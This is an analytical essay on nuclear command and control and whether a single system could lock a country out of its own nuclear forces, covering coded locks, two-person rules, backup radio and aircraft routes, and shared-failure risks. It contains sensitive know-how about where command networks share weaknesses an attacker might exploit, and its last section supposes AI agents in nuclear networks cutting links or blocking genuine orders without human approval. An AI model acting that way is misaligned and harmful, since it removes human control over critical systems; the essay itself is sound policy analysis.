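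Staff protect some weapons more simply, by removing an essential part and storing it securely elsewhere until an emergency action message authorises use. The weapon would stay incomplete if the message were blocked, and staff would have less time to fit the part if it came late. The US unit guarding American weapons intended for allied aircraft in Europe must also receive valid orders through two channels, apparently the American and the NATO one, before handing them over. Like the Navy's second-source rule for submarines, this guards against a forged order, but the loss of either channel stops the handover.

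### What "command disable" means

Some American weapons have a command disablement system, which may be inside or outside the weapon. It makes the warhead inoperable without an explosion, but only when a person activates it. A crew could presumably use it if an enemy was about to capture the weapon.

The Pentagon's handbook describes "manual activation" and says that the system needs a human to start it, but does not say how far away that person can be. If the person has to stand beside the weapon, an attacker on a network cannot use the system at all. If the person can send a signal from elsewhere, protecting that signal becomes very important. Nothing in the public handbooks suggests that a single switch could disable the whole American arsenal.

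Another device, the active protection system, senses attempts to reach a weapon's critical components and damages or destroys them without human action. A false alarm could therefore damage a working weapon, and the owner would have to repair it rather than enter a code. But the device reacts to tampering with the weapon itself, so the handbook's description gives no reason to think a network could trigger it. Neither system is installed on every weapon.

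The public can know what the devices are for but not how they fail, so outsiders cannot take this analysis much further. A 2010 Department of Energy order, since replaced, restricted information that could help an adversary "deny the authorized use of nuclear weapons". The department's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) still protects this category of information.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

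Commanders have sometimes feared a lockout more than an unauthorised launch. The best-known example is the dispute over the Minuteman force, whose first locks may have done little to prevent unauthorised use.

The former launch officer Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had installed locks but set them all to eight zeros, a combination every crew knew. He recalled that, under the launch checklist of his day, crews had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in a digit other than zero. In his account, the command worried far less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime order.

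Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought the locks had worked since his time in office. When Blair told him otherwise in 2004, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

The Air Force denies that anyone ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The military gave that answer when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on reporting by Foreign Policy.

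Blair (2015) responded by citing technical manuals. Under the June 1973 manual, crews were to leave the code switches at eight zeros in normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. An unlock code first appeared in a launch checklist in a March 1978 manual. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and send it to crews in an emergency action message instead.

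The denial could still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning a switch on the panel made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment. The Air Force might therefore argue that the zeros were only a setting and that the real code was stored in the machinery. That would also fit the official history, which describes a code inside the launch control centre. But the crews would still have had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, which was Blair's main point and which the Air Force's short denial does not address.

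Blair's claim about the commanders' motives has weaker support because it rests on his own account rather than on a memo from the people who chose the setting. It is still plausible, since the American military resisted coded locks for years, partly for fear that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. Strategic Air Command may not have disobeyed a presidential order, because Kennedy's directive of June 1962 required locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the Minuteman missiles were in the United States.

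The 1977 change followed from a plan to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, so each crew would be on duty more often, and it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. Because a sleeping officer cannot check a colleague, the command added a technical barrier in the form of a code that the crew did not have.

According to Blair, ground crews needed an order to launch lawfully before 1977 but could have launched without one. The change that year made it much harder for a rogue crew to launch a missile, but it also meant that a crew could not launch if the message failed to reach it.

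### Two people in a launch centre

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present for any critical act, each knowing enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

In a Minuteman launch control centre, both officers have to turn their keys and switches at the same time to send a "launch vote" to the missiles. The missiles need votes from two crews before they will launch. Either officer can therefore block their own crew's vote by refusing.

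A single officer who refuses to take part cannot block a launch, because any two of the squadron's five crews can provide the votes. The missiles would stay in their silos only if at least four crews failed or refused to vote. Even if each crew had an independent one in ten chance of not voting, that would happen only about once in 2,000 launches. According to Wiese, several launch control centres can also override one that tries to stop an authorised launch. The two-vote requirement prevents a rogue crew from launching on its own.

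The figure of one in 2,000 holds only if the crews fail independently, but in 2010 a single faulty centre cut off all five crews from their missiles, however many were willing to vote. An Air Force officer told Wiese that there are "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". That is hard to reconcile with the loose circuit card, unless he was also counting the aircraft that can launch the missiles when the ground centres cannot.

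A submarine has no neighbouring crew to outvote a captain or executive officer who refuses. Officers are also right to hesitate if an order contains an error or two messages contradict each other, and having two officers makes it more likely that someone will notice the problem. An attacker who could not stop a message might still cause a delay by making the crew doubt it.

### Two people with a toolbox

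The two-person rule helps prevent a lockdown during maintenance. An insider who wanted to plant a faulty part would have to deceive or recruit a trained colleague at every site.

The two-person rule works best against sabotage that a colleague can see, such as opening the wrong panel or using an unfamiliar tool. Watching someone install a software update does not reveal what is in it, and both technicians may unknowingly load a file that a third person corrupted months earlier. The Pentagon therefore also requires specialists to certify software and equipment before anyone uses them with nuclear weapons. As the military replaces old electronics with software, this certification will matter more and the second person at the silo somewhat less.

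The two-person rule also protects the codes, though people do not always follow it. Three members of a Minot missile crew once fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Crew Punished*, the Air Force removed them from missile duty, cut their pay for two months and disciplined six other officers. The magazine also reported that investigators found the codes had stayed in locked containers and that only the crew knew the combinations.

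If the investigators had been less sure, the Air Force might have had to replace the codes. Suspicion alone can therefore create a lot of work, and someone who wanted to disrupt a missile force might only need to make its owners doubt their codes.

Violations go beyond one sleepy crew. Blair cites a list, obtained through a freedom of information request, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They included mechanical failures, security lapses and some intentional breaches of safety rules. The total is a poor measure of the danger because it counts both broken handling equipment and deliberate violations. But the list does show that a written rule doesn't guarantee two alert people.

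### Screening the people

Before officials let anyone near an American nuclear weapon without an escort, they investigate the candidate's background, check his health and qualifications, read his personnel file and interview him. They keep evaluating him in the job and remove him if they lose confidence in him. This screening is part of the Pentagon's reliability programme, which also covers people who handle the sealed cards that crews use to authenticate an order.

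Screening serves both halves of the always/never requirement. The Air Force wants to find people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when they receive one. Against a lockdown, screening helps mainly by making it harder for a foreign government to place or recruit an insider.

It does not catch everyone. In 2014, an investigation found that 11 senior missile officers had used cocaine and ecstasy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. The investigators also discovered cheating on the monthly certification exams, and the Air Force decertified 92 officers.

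That is about as many officers as the whole Minuteman force needs on duty at one time, since nine squadrons with five two-person crews each require 90. The missiles still had crews because the Air Force has enough officers for several shifts. But a programme that removed many unreliable people at once could leave a force short of trained officers. There is no evidence that any of these officers wanted to sabotage a missile. Cheating is still worrying, because a crew that does not know its equipment well will take longer to recover from a fault.

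### What guards and physical devices can do

Guards and barriers offer the strongest protection against a lockdown that blocks access to the weapons. The Pentagon wants its guards to deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat an intruder, and it tests them in mock attacks. A hacker can blank a guard's screen but cannot move a concrete barrier or take possession of a warhead. As long as the guards hold the site, technicians can eventually reach the weapons, even if they have to force a door.

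Guards can also stop a launch without any network. Blair says that several times during the Cold War, Strategic Air Command's instruments wrongly indicated that a missile was about to launch, and a security team drove to the silo and parked its truck on the lid. If the lid had blown open, the truck should have fallen in and crushed the missile.

Guards have no equivalent way to make a missile launch. They cannot supply a missing code or cast a crew's vote, and parking a truck does not help when a communications link is down. In the 2010 outage, guards could check the silos, but only the launch crews could restore contact. An officer could in principle drive a written order to a launch control centre, but the crew would still need to authenticate it, and the journey could easily take longer than the warning time of an attack.

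The devices inside a warhead have a similar limitation. A "stronglink" is a switch that keeps electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. It lets electricity through only after receiving one complicated pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. Modern safety rules require two independent stronglinks. One needs a signal that a person enters and the weapon cannot store, while the other responds to the weapon's movement along its expected path. "Weaklinks" are parts that fail early in a fire or crash, which leaves the weapon unable to explode.

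No failure on a distant network can remove these switches, so they make a remotely triggered nuclear explosion very unlikely. However, they cannot restore a missing signal. In safety terms, it is a success when a stronglink receives the wrong pattern and locks in the safe position, or when a weaklink fails and the weapon needs repair.

The military tests whether orders get through. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything needed to commit a weapon. Tests include simulated Minuteman launches twice a year and yearly launches through the airborne system.

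Strategic Command does not combine this probability with its estimate of whether the weapon will work, so the overall chance of success is unknown. If each were 95%, the combined figure would be about 90%. Even a combined figure would mostly reflect ordinary failures, because scheduled tests cannot measure how well the system would work while a capable opponent was interfering with it.

### Submarines and the missing code

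For most of the Cold War, American missile submarines did not need a code from outside to launch their missiles. The Navy argued successfully for years against requiring one, because submarines are hard to reach by radio and few outsiders could get near their weapons.

After the Cold War, a government commission on fail-safe measures recommended a device that would make a launch depend on an outside message. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Navy to comply, and President Clinton later made the order a presidential directive, according to an article published by the Naval Submarine League. The article calls the device "use control" and distinguishes it from a permissive action link (PAL). The combination to the safe that holds the firing key reportedly arrives with the launch order.

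The change made an unauthorised launch from a submarine much harder. But it removed a protection against a lockdown, because a crew that is cut off can no longer fire even if its officers are certain that their country has been destroyed. The United States accepted that drawback once a surprise Soviet attack seemed less likely.

Britain made the opposite choice. In 2007 the BBC reported that British submarine commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (AFP, 2007) reports that the Ministry of Defence did not deny this, and said PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" because a launch needs the cooperation of key people among a crew of 150. In 1995 a member of the House of Lords had asked whether the American-made Trident missiles would have coded locks and whether these would be under exclusive British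 control. The minister declined to discuss the details and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent" (Hansard, 1995).

In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was once the ministry's senior policy officer for nuclear command, writes that the British system has no permissive action links (PALs), "either physical or electronic". He infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. Only the prime minister may order a strike. If the prime minister dies, that authority passes to a deputy whom the prime minister named in a crisis. The safeguards against misuse are therefore the crew's obedience and the number of people a launch requires.

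Britain chose this arrangement because a large attack could destroy its government and its transmitters at once. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders with instructions for that case. A commander may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that such an attack has happened.

The letter would not solve every lockdown. Suppose a fault blocked the transmitters while London was unharmed and the prime minister wanted to give an order. The commander's checks should then show that Britain still exists, so the letter should stay shut. The submarine could physically fire but would have no authority to do so. British missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, which would give London time to try the several routes an order can take. The submarine stays silent on patrol, though, so London could not count on a reply to confirm that a message had arrived.

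Britain's arrangement protects well against a withheld code, but it would be dangerous in a country where the government did not trust its officers. It would also be poorly suited to land-based missiles or bombs, which intruders can reach more easily than a submarine at sea.

### Russia and Pakistan

Russia and France also require a code from the head of state, according to AFP, but the details are much less certain than for the United States. The best public evidence of Russian central control comes from Ukraine. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had physical control of the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not use it, because the weapons depended on codes and a command system that Russia controlled.

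Ukraine is probably the clearest case of codes keeping a government from using the nuclear weapons on its soil. Moscow didn't need to hack anything because it already had the codes. This was not quite a lockdown as defined here, because Ukraine had never commanded the weapons. With enough time, Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the controls or rebuilt the warheads, so the codes may only have delayed Ukrainian control rather than permanently prevented it. Russia also has an emergency launch system, called Perimeter, to guard against the loss of its own leaders.

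After 2001 the United States considered sharing PAL technology with Pakistan to protect its nuclear arsenal from terrorists. American officials decided that the law did not allow this, and Pakistani officials feared that the devices would contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States lock down the arsenal. The United States instead spent about $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training.

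American officials believed that Pakistan had developed its own coded locks. No outsider has publicly confirmed how these work, which weapons have them, or whether a local commander could receive the codes early in a crisis. Giving commanders the codes early would make it harder to lock Pakistan out of its weapons, but Pakistan would also have to trust more people not to use them.

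## Could one system disable every part of a nuclear force at once?

It would be hard for one system to keep America's land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all disabled for long, because the three forces differ so much. No public document describes a computer that controls all three. A short interruption of orders to all of them is more plausible, because those orders start in the same few command centres.

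### What a single controlling system would need

To lock down a whole nuclear force, one system would need four things at once:

- a connection to each force, or to something each force depends on
- authority or access that each force's equipment accepts
- no working route around it
- effects that last longer than repairs take

American nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers are most closely connected at the top, where they share the command centres that write orders, the planning software and the hardened AEHF satellites. Further down, they use separate connections. A Minuteman missile gets its commands from underground launch centres through buried cables. A submarine on patrol receives a broadcast without replying. A bomber has several radios and a crew who can fly it without help from a network.

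A system that controlled the message software in every command centre could stop orders from going out. That control would not extend to a submarine's launch equipment, to the bombs in an aircraft, or to storage sites, whose doors depend on separate alarms, locks and guards. One system therefore threatens the use of nuclear weapons more than people's ability to move, monitor or reach them.

How much authority the system needs depends on its purpose. To make a missile carry out a command, it would need valid codes or direct access to the missile's electronics. A false message recalling bombers would have to pass the crews' checks. Blocking a genuine order takes no codes, only control of the links that carry it. But the attacker must keep every route closed, because a single message that gets through ends the lockdown for whoever receives it.

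Repair times also make the attacker's task harder. Staff can reload the software in a command centre or hand its work to another centre, perhaps within hours. Damage to the weapons' electronics would last much longer, but Minuteman missiles, Trident missiles and bombers have different electronics, so an attacker would need a separate method for each. Most of the parts that all three forces share are those that staff could bypass soonest. Encryption equipment may be an exception, since every force needs it and replacing a faulty device everywhere could be slow.

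A country with only one kind of nuclear force is more vulnerable to a single fault. A design fault in Britain's only class of missile submarines could affect its entire arsenal, even though those submarines can apparently launch without a code from outside.

### Command posts on the ground and in the air

The Pentagon's command centre has several fixed alternates. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, warns that adversaries know where these sites are and would probably destroy them in a "decapitation" attack, which aims to eliminate the president and his successors and cut communications before the United States can retaliate. Edelman, the Pentagon's senior policy official from 2005 to 2009, has more confidence in mobile command posts.

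An alternate command centre's software matters more than its location if the lockdown comes through a network. A distant bunker protects against a bomb that destroys the Pentagon, but much less against a faulty update that both sites install. Public sources do not show how much the centres' software differs. Cortino and Murphy also mention ground-mobile command posts, but very little information about what these can do is public.

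If the ground centres failed, the president or the defence secretary could consult advisers and issue orders from an E-4B aircraft, of which there are only four. The forces would still need working receivers to get those orders.

The E-6B can also launch Minuteman missiles itself. The Navy has sixteen of these aircraft, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le nouvel « avion Doomsday » de la Marine a été retardé* (2026). During the Cold War, airborne launch equipment forced Soviet planners to aim at every silo, because destroying the launch control centres would no longer have been enough to prevent a launch. The equipment would also help in a lockdown, because its radio signal bypasses both the underground centres and their cables.

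An aircraft cannot replace everything those centres do. Its crew can carry out a valid order only if the aircraft is within radio range of the silos and the missiles are in working condition. One crew could not take over the daily monitoring and maintenance of hundreds of missiles, so the airborne system would do little to restore normal control.

### Radio to submarines

The E-6B also relays orders to submarines by very low frequency radio. These waves are 10 to 100 kilometres long, so transmitters on land need towers hundreds of metres high. The aircraft instead trails two wires, one about 8.5 kilometres long and the other about 1.5 kilometres. It flies in slow, tight circles above 6,000 metres so that the longer wire hangs almost straight down, which makes the transmission more efficient. Báo Mới's *Hải quân Mỹ chi 1,13 tỉ USD đặt thêm 3 máy bay* (2026), which draws on reporting by The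 War Zone, says the signal reaches about 18 metres below the surface, depending on the frequency, the water and the receiver.

A submarine has to bring an antenna fairly close to the surface to receive messages. The link is slow but fast enough for a nuclear order. At a hypothetical 50 bits per second, a 150-character message at eight bits per character would take 24 seconds.

Low-frequency radio also has an advantage over ordinary long-distance radio, which uses high frequencies that bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. American tests in 1958 and 1962 showed that high-altitude nuclear explosions disturb this layer and could easily disrupt such communications. According to Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse Survivable Low Frequency Communication System* (2025), Air Force commanders had this weakness in mind when they planned a low-frequency network.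 Radio links that depend on different physics protect the force against a single physical disturbance.

Submarines have not always had enough such links. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Link Boomers Triad's Best* (1988) called the connections from the president to the submarines "few, fragile, and one-way". It quoted Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, who thought Soviet missiles could not destroy the submarines but could destroy some of the communications facilities the submarines relied on. Satellites have improved since then, so the article is a poor guide to today's network. But it also pointed out that a submarine can survive an attack and still be useless without a message. That remains true of American submarines, whose crews need codes from outside.

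The United States has also retired some of its more unusual backup systems. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, developed in 1961 and no longer in service, was a missile payload that would have broadcast launch codes if leaders could not transmit them. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* notes that the Navy shut down its extremely low frequency transmitters in 2004. Their signals reached submarines at greater depths than very low frequency radio can. Both systems were expensive and limited, but they had little in common with the remaining communication routes.

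The E-6B will have to stay in service for years. Coughlan reports in *US Navy Accepts Next-Generation Aircraft To Modernize Strategic Communications* that the Navy accepted the first airframe for the E-6B's successor, the E-130J, on 15 October 2026. Contractors still have to install and test the mission equipment. Báo Mới puts the decision to start low-rate production in April 2029 and the start of operational testing in June 2033 at the earliest. These dates make Cortino and Murphy's expectation of the late 2020s look even less realistic.

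The Navy plans to buy 31 E-130Js, nearly double the present fleet. The E-130J is slower than the E-6B and cannot fly as high, but it can use smaller airfields (An ninh Thủ đô, *Hải quân Mỹ tiếp nhận máy bay C-130J đầu tiên*, 2026). If the aircraft were spread among more airfields, a computer failure at one base would ground fewer of them.

### Aircraft in the air and aircraft on alert

Published accounts often don't clearly distinguish aircraft in flight from those on ground alert, which are parked with a crew ready to take off. In a surprise attack, that difference could determine whether a backup works.

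From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air at all times. The E-6B now performs that mission. The Vanguard USA's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for the E-130J TACAMO aircraft* reports that the Navy's wing flies the E-6B "around the clock" and also operates Looking Glass. This could mean that the wing has some aircraft in the air at any hour, but it does not establish that one with the right crew is always close enough to the silos to launch their missiles.

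There are good reasons to doubt it. In October 2024, The National Interest's *Would America Survive a Nuclear First Strike?* reported that Republican Congressman Bacon wanted the country to consider restarting an airborne alert, a ground-mobile alert or both, and that his Democratic colleague Seth Moulton agreed. They would have had no reason to talk of restarting an airborne alert if one had been continuous at the time. Officials also said that nobody had activated the airborne launch system in the 2010 outage.

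The Pentagon handbook is still the safest source on the E-4B's alert status, and it describes an aircraft on ground alert. The Congressional Research Service describes the E-4B and the E-6B but does not give the alert status of either. E-6Bs evidently fly often, but there is no public information on whether one that can launch Minuteman missiles is in position at a given moment.

### Bombers and repairs by hand

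A bomber in flight is hard to lock down because its crew can navigate, check messages and operate the aircraft even if every network at their base has failed. But they still need the order and the codes, and would have to turn back if they heard nothing.

Getting a bomber ready is a bigger problem. The Air Force took its bombers off constant alert in 1991, so in peacetime its staff would have to take weapons out of storage and load them. A failure of storage doors, maintenance records or planning software could delay this by hours or days. Bombers are therefore a much better backup in a crisis that has built over a week than in a surprise attack.

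Technicians and guards can restore access and maintenance at a weapon site, but they can't supply a missing order, and the work is slow. If each of the three missile bases could repair ten missiles a day, an invented and probably optimistic figure, repairing all 400 would take about two weeks.

### What one shared fault does to three routes

Backups help less if they are likely to fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order can travel by three routes and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

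Now suppose that a tenth of each route's failures have a single cause that stops all three, such as a bad update to software they all use. This shared cause occurs with probability 0.005. Each route also fails independently with probability 0.045, so the chance that all three do so together is about 0.00009. The total chance of losing all three routes is then about 0.0051, or roughly once in 200 attempts. That is some 40 times higher than before, even though each route is just as reliable.

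About 98% of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth route with the same weakness would barely reduce the chance of total failure, which would stay at about 0.005. Replacing one of the three routes with one that lacks the weakness would reduce it to about 0.00035, more than a dozen times lower. By this reasoning, an old radio that shares nothing with the other equipment can reduce the risk more than several modern links.

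The example treats failures as random, but an attacker would look for the shared weakness. The risk would then depend on whether they could find and use it, which can't be measured from the rate of ordinary breakdowns.

Nobody outside the government can calculate the real figure, but there are several places where American backups might share a cause of failure.

Command centres, aircraft and crews can use different radio links but run the same software at each end. A bad update to that software could then disable the satellite and low-frequency links together, even if a storm would affect them independently.

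**Suppliers.** Lockheed Martin is building the next warning satellites for geosynchronous orbit, the E-130J's airframe and the new equipment for sending launch commands to Minuteman missiles from aircraft. Northrop Grumman is responsible for the two warning satellites for the far north and for fitting out the E-130J. Products from the same company may share subcontractors, components or development tools, and the Pentagon would need to check whether these do. A common supplier does not prove a common weakness, because a company can write entirely separate software for each product.

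**Timing signals.** Encrypted radios and digital networks need synchronized clocks, and many civilian and military systems get the time from GPS satellites. If several nuclear communication links relied on GPS and its signal was wrong, they could fail at the same time. Accurate clocks at each site would keep them working for a while. It is not publicly known which links depend on GPS or how long they could work without it.

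Losing the AEHF satellites could affect both the leaders' conference and the order itself. Conventional forces use these satellites every day, so ordinary faults should be noticed early, but more people and equipment are also connected to them.

A fault that grounded the E-6B fleet would currently remove both the airborne relay to submarines and the airborne launch system for silos. The Pentagon has decided to split these jobs between different aircraft, which should make it harder for one fault to remove both, although that may not have been the reason for the decision.

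### How survivable is the command network?

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) that the American, Russian and Chinese nuclear command networks are all becoming more vulnerable to non-nuclear attacks. His article in *International Security* (Acton, 2018) attributes the danger to equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten this equipment, even though some of it is in space and some is far from any likely battlefield.

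A conventional war could weaken nuclear command even if no one planned a lockdown. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) points out that each side might attack the other's command and communication systems to gain an advantage, which would weaken nuclear command wherever it shares equipment with conventional command.

Other scholars share his concern. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that weak command systems undermine an assumption in much of the literature on nuclear strategy, that a country can easily keep enough weapons safe to retaliate after an attack. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* adds that accurate weapons have made bunkers less safe and that better sensors have made mobile equipment easier to find. Cortino and Murphy, citing a later study by Acton (2024), write that experts often question whether the communications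 would survive.

This is good evidence that a determined opponent could damage several parts of the network, but weaker evidence that one system could lock down the whole force. Most of the threats described are missiles, jammers and other weapons that attack one target or one kind of target at a time. A state that used them against every route would be fighting a large war, and the victim would know it was happening.

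The opposing argument is that a total lockdown of the American force would have to disable satellites, cables, low-frequency transmitters and aircraft before anyone used the routes that were left. Chatham House acknowledges that experts disagree about the extent of the cyber threat to nuclear command, and suggests that the secrecy around the equipment makes some of them doubt that such an attack is feasible. The Space Force wants to add more routes. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens by quoting the service's chief, General Saltzman, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. His question is about weapons that destroy satellites one by one, not about faults in shared software.

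The Cold War gives another reason for caution about the more alarming claims. American officials worried then that the Soviet Union could destroy or paralyse their command network. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, asks whether those officials exaggerated Soviet abilities, and notes that Soviet officials had very similar fears about their own network. Officials know their own system's faults but can only guess at the enemy's difficulties, so both sides may have overestimated the danger. Even Edelman, who wants more money for command systems, writes of the possibility, "however slight", of a successful decapitation attack with nuclear weapons.

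The case for diversity is stronger than Acton's argument when the loss is total and lasting. An attacker would have to find a weakness shared by very different machines, or prepare many separate attacks and carry them out together, and there is no public evidence that anyone can do either. Acton's argument is more convincing about partial losses, which would be much easier to cause. The main problem with the case for diversity is that outsiders can count the routes but cannot check that they are independent.

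Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations under attack. His criticism seems fair, because scheduled tests reveal little about how systems would perform in an attack.

### What could be lost, and for how long

The table gives rough judgements because there are no published recovery times for a deliberate lockdown. They apply to an attack through a network, with none of the sites physically destroyed.

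| Force | For minutes or hours | For days | For weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Orders, monitoring and normal launch control, as happened to one squadron in 2010 | Alarms and maintenance at many silos, if the fault keeps returning | Missiles with damaged electronics; the only public claim of such a weakness is disputed |
| Submarines at sea | Receipt of an order | Contact with some submarines, if several routes or a common type of receiver fails | Launch ability, if equipment was faulty before departure; no known case |
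| Bombers | Contact with crews; current planning data | Loading and dispersal | Availability of some aircraft or weapons, if repairs need scarce parts |

The most plausible total lockdown is a loss of orders to all three forces for several minutes. It would require a fault in something every command centre shares, such as the message software, and would end when staff got one route working to each force. If an attack was already on its way, orders could still arrive too late for the land-based missiles. Submarines could still carry out the order afterwards, as could any surviving bombers that were already loaded.

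Keeping all three forces out of action for days would be much harder. Staff would have time to send up aircraft, bring in equipment and compare messages received by different routes. The attacker would have to stop these efforts too, without knowing exactly what the staff were trying. But the backups would also become less reliable, because aircraft have to land and small groups of specialists get tired. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* lists "enduring control of surviving forces" among the system's functions, which is a much larger task than sending one order.

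No public evidence shows that a single command can disable every American nuclear weapon, or that any one computer has a working connection to all the launch equipment. The public record also contains no test in which the military lost its usual routes to silos, submarines and bombers at the same moment and had to recover. Classified tests of this kind may exist, and they would be the best evidence on whether the backups are independent.

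Even less is known about other countries. Edelman reports that Russia and China have invested in deep underground command posts, which suggests that they worry about losing control of their forces. No public information shows whether those posts have separate software and communications or would fail together with the systems they are supposed to replace.

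## Does AI make a single controlling system more likely?

AI makes a single controlling system somewhat more likely, mainly because a military might give one program access to many parts of its nuclear command network that are now separate. No public evidence shows that any country has done this. American officials have promised that people will always decide whether to launch, but that promise does not cover software that blocks an order after a person gives it.

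### What AI does in nuclear command now

Discussions of nuclear AI mix two kinds of software. One sorts data, for example by picking out a missile's track among thousands of sensor readings. The other is the language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, which writes text and computer code. Engineers can use a language model to build an "agent" that carries out a series of steps on a computer without a person approving each one. An agent with wide permissions is the greater concern for a lockdown because it can make changes to other machines.

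According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American warning systems already use "semi-automated" technology to detect and track possible launches. More advanced AI could improve how these systems process, check and present their data.

In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp mention only one current nuclear use of AI, which is cyber defence. They say nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp are outside observers, so this is an informed judgement rather than official confirmation.

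In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers suggest that AI could help orders reach their destination quickly and securely. They also mention intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics. Congress has also named planning and modelling how weapons work as promising uses.

The same officers rule out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. General Cotton, speaking as head of Strategic Command, said his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that takes over the American arsenal in the 1983 film *WarGames*, according to Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons*.

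However, the officers want people "in or at least on the loop", which would allow software to act without prior approval. A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. If software cuts a communication link in a fraction of a second, a person on the loop will only find out afterwards.

The table lists each use with the kind of fault that could contribute to a lockdown. The last column is inference, since no government has published such an analysis.

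| Use of AI | Public status in late 2026 | Possible contribution to a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Defending NC3 networks | Work under way, according to Scharre and Depp | Software cuts off a healthy terminal or link |
| Carrying orders | Proposed by officers | An order takes a failed route or arrives late |
| Processing warning data | Partly automated; more AI proposed | Leaders learn of an attack too late to launch land-based missiles |
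| Planning | Congress sees a benefit | No new strike options |
| Maintenance and logistics | Proposed by officers | Missiles wait for parts or inspections |
| Modelling how weapons work | Congress sees a benefit | Engineers wrongly lose confidence in a type of warhead |
| Deciding to launch | Ruled out by officials | None directly; the danger is unauthorised use |

Nobody outside the government can say which of the more than 150 NC3 systems contain AI or what that AI is permitted to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, calls the evidence on how militaries will put AI into nuclear systems "nascent" at best.

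The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, uses AI to organise incoming information, and part of the strategy includes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). The article warns that several models working together can produce cascading failures. The strategy shows that planners are thinking about AI and NC3 together, but it does not prove that anyone has connected such models to nuclear equipment.

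Even less public information is available about other countries. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States doesn't. It is not publicly known whether Russia has added modern AI to Perimeter, its emergency launch system.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the agreement encouraging but points out that it is not binding. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step.

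It sets a principle without defining which systems it covers. The Irregular Warfare Center is harsher, writing that China is building military AI "while declining to define the limits". Both descriptions fit the facts, because a government can accept human control of launch without addressing software used in warning, planning or communications.

Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, either. Help Net Security compares the problem with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but an AI model gives off no such signal. Even someone with a complete copy of the model's code could not reliably predict what it would do in a crisis, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to hand over nuclear software for inspection.

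American law goes further than the joint statement. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act for the 2025 financial year, the U.S. Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The provision covers how weapons function, how commanders' messages are validated, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this principle to the position Biden and Xi had taken.

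The section's references to weapons and messages are the parts relevant to a lockdown. A program that disabled a working missile or rejected a genuine order would violate the policy even if it launched nothing. But the section only states a policy, and it doesn't set a test for the software, require a backup or make any official responsible for checking.

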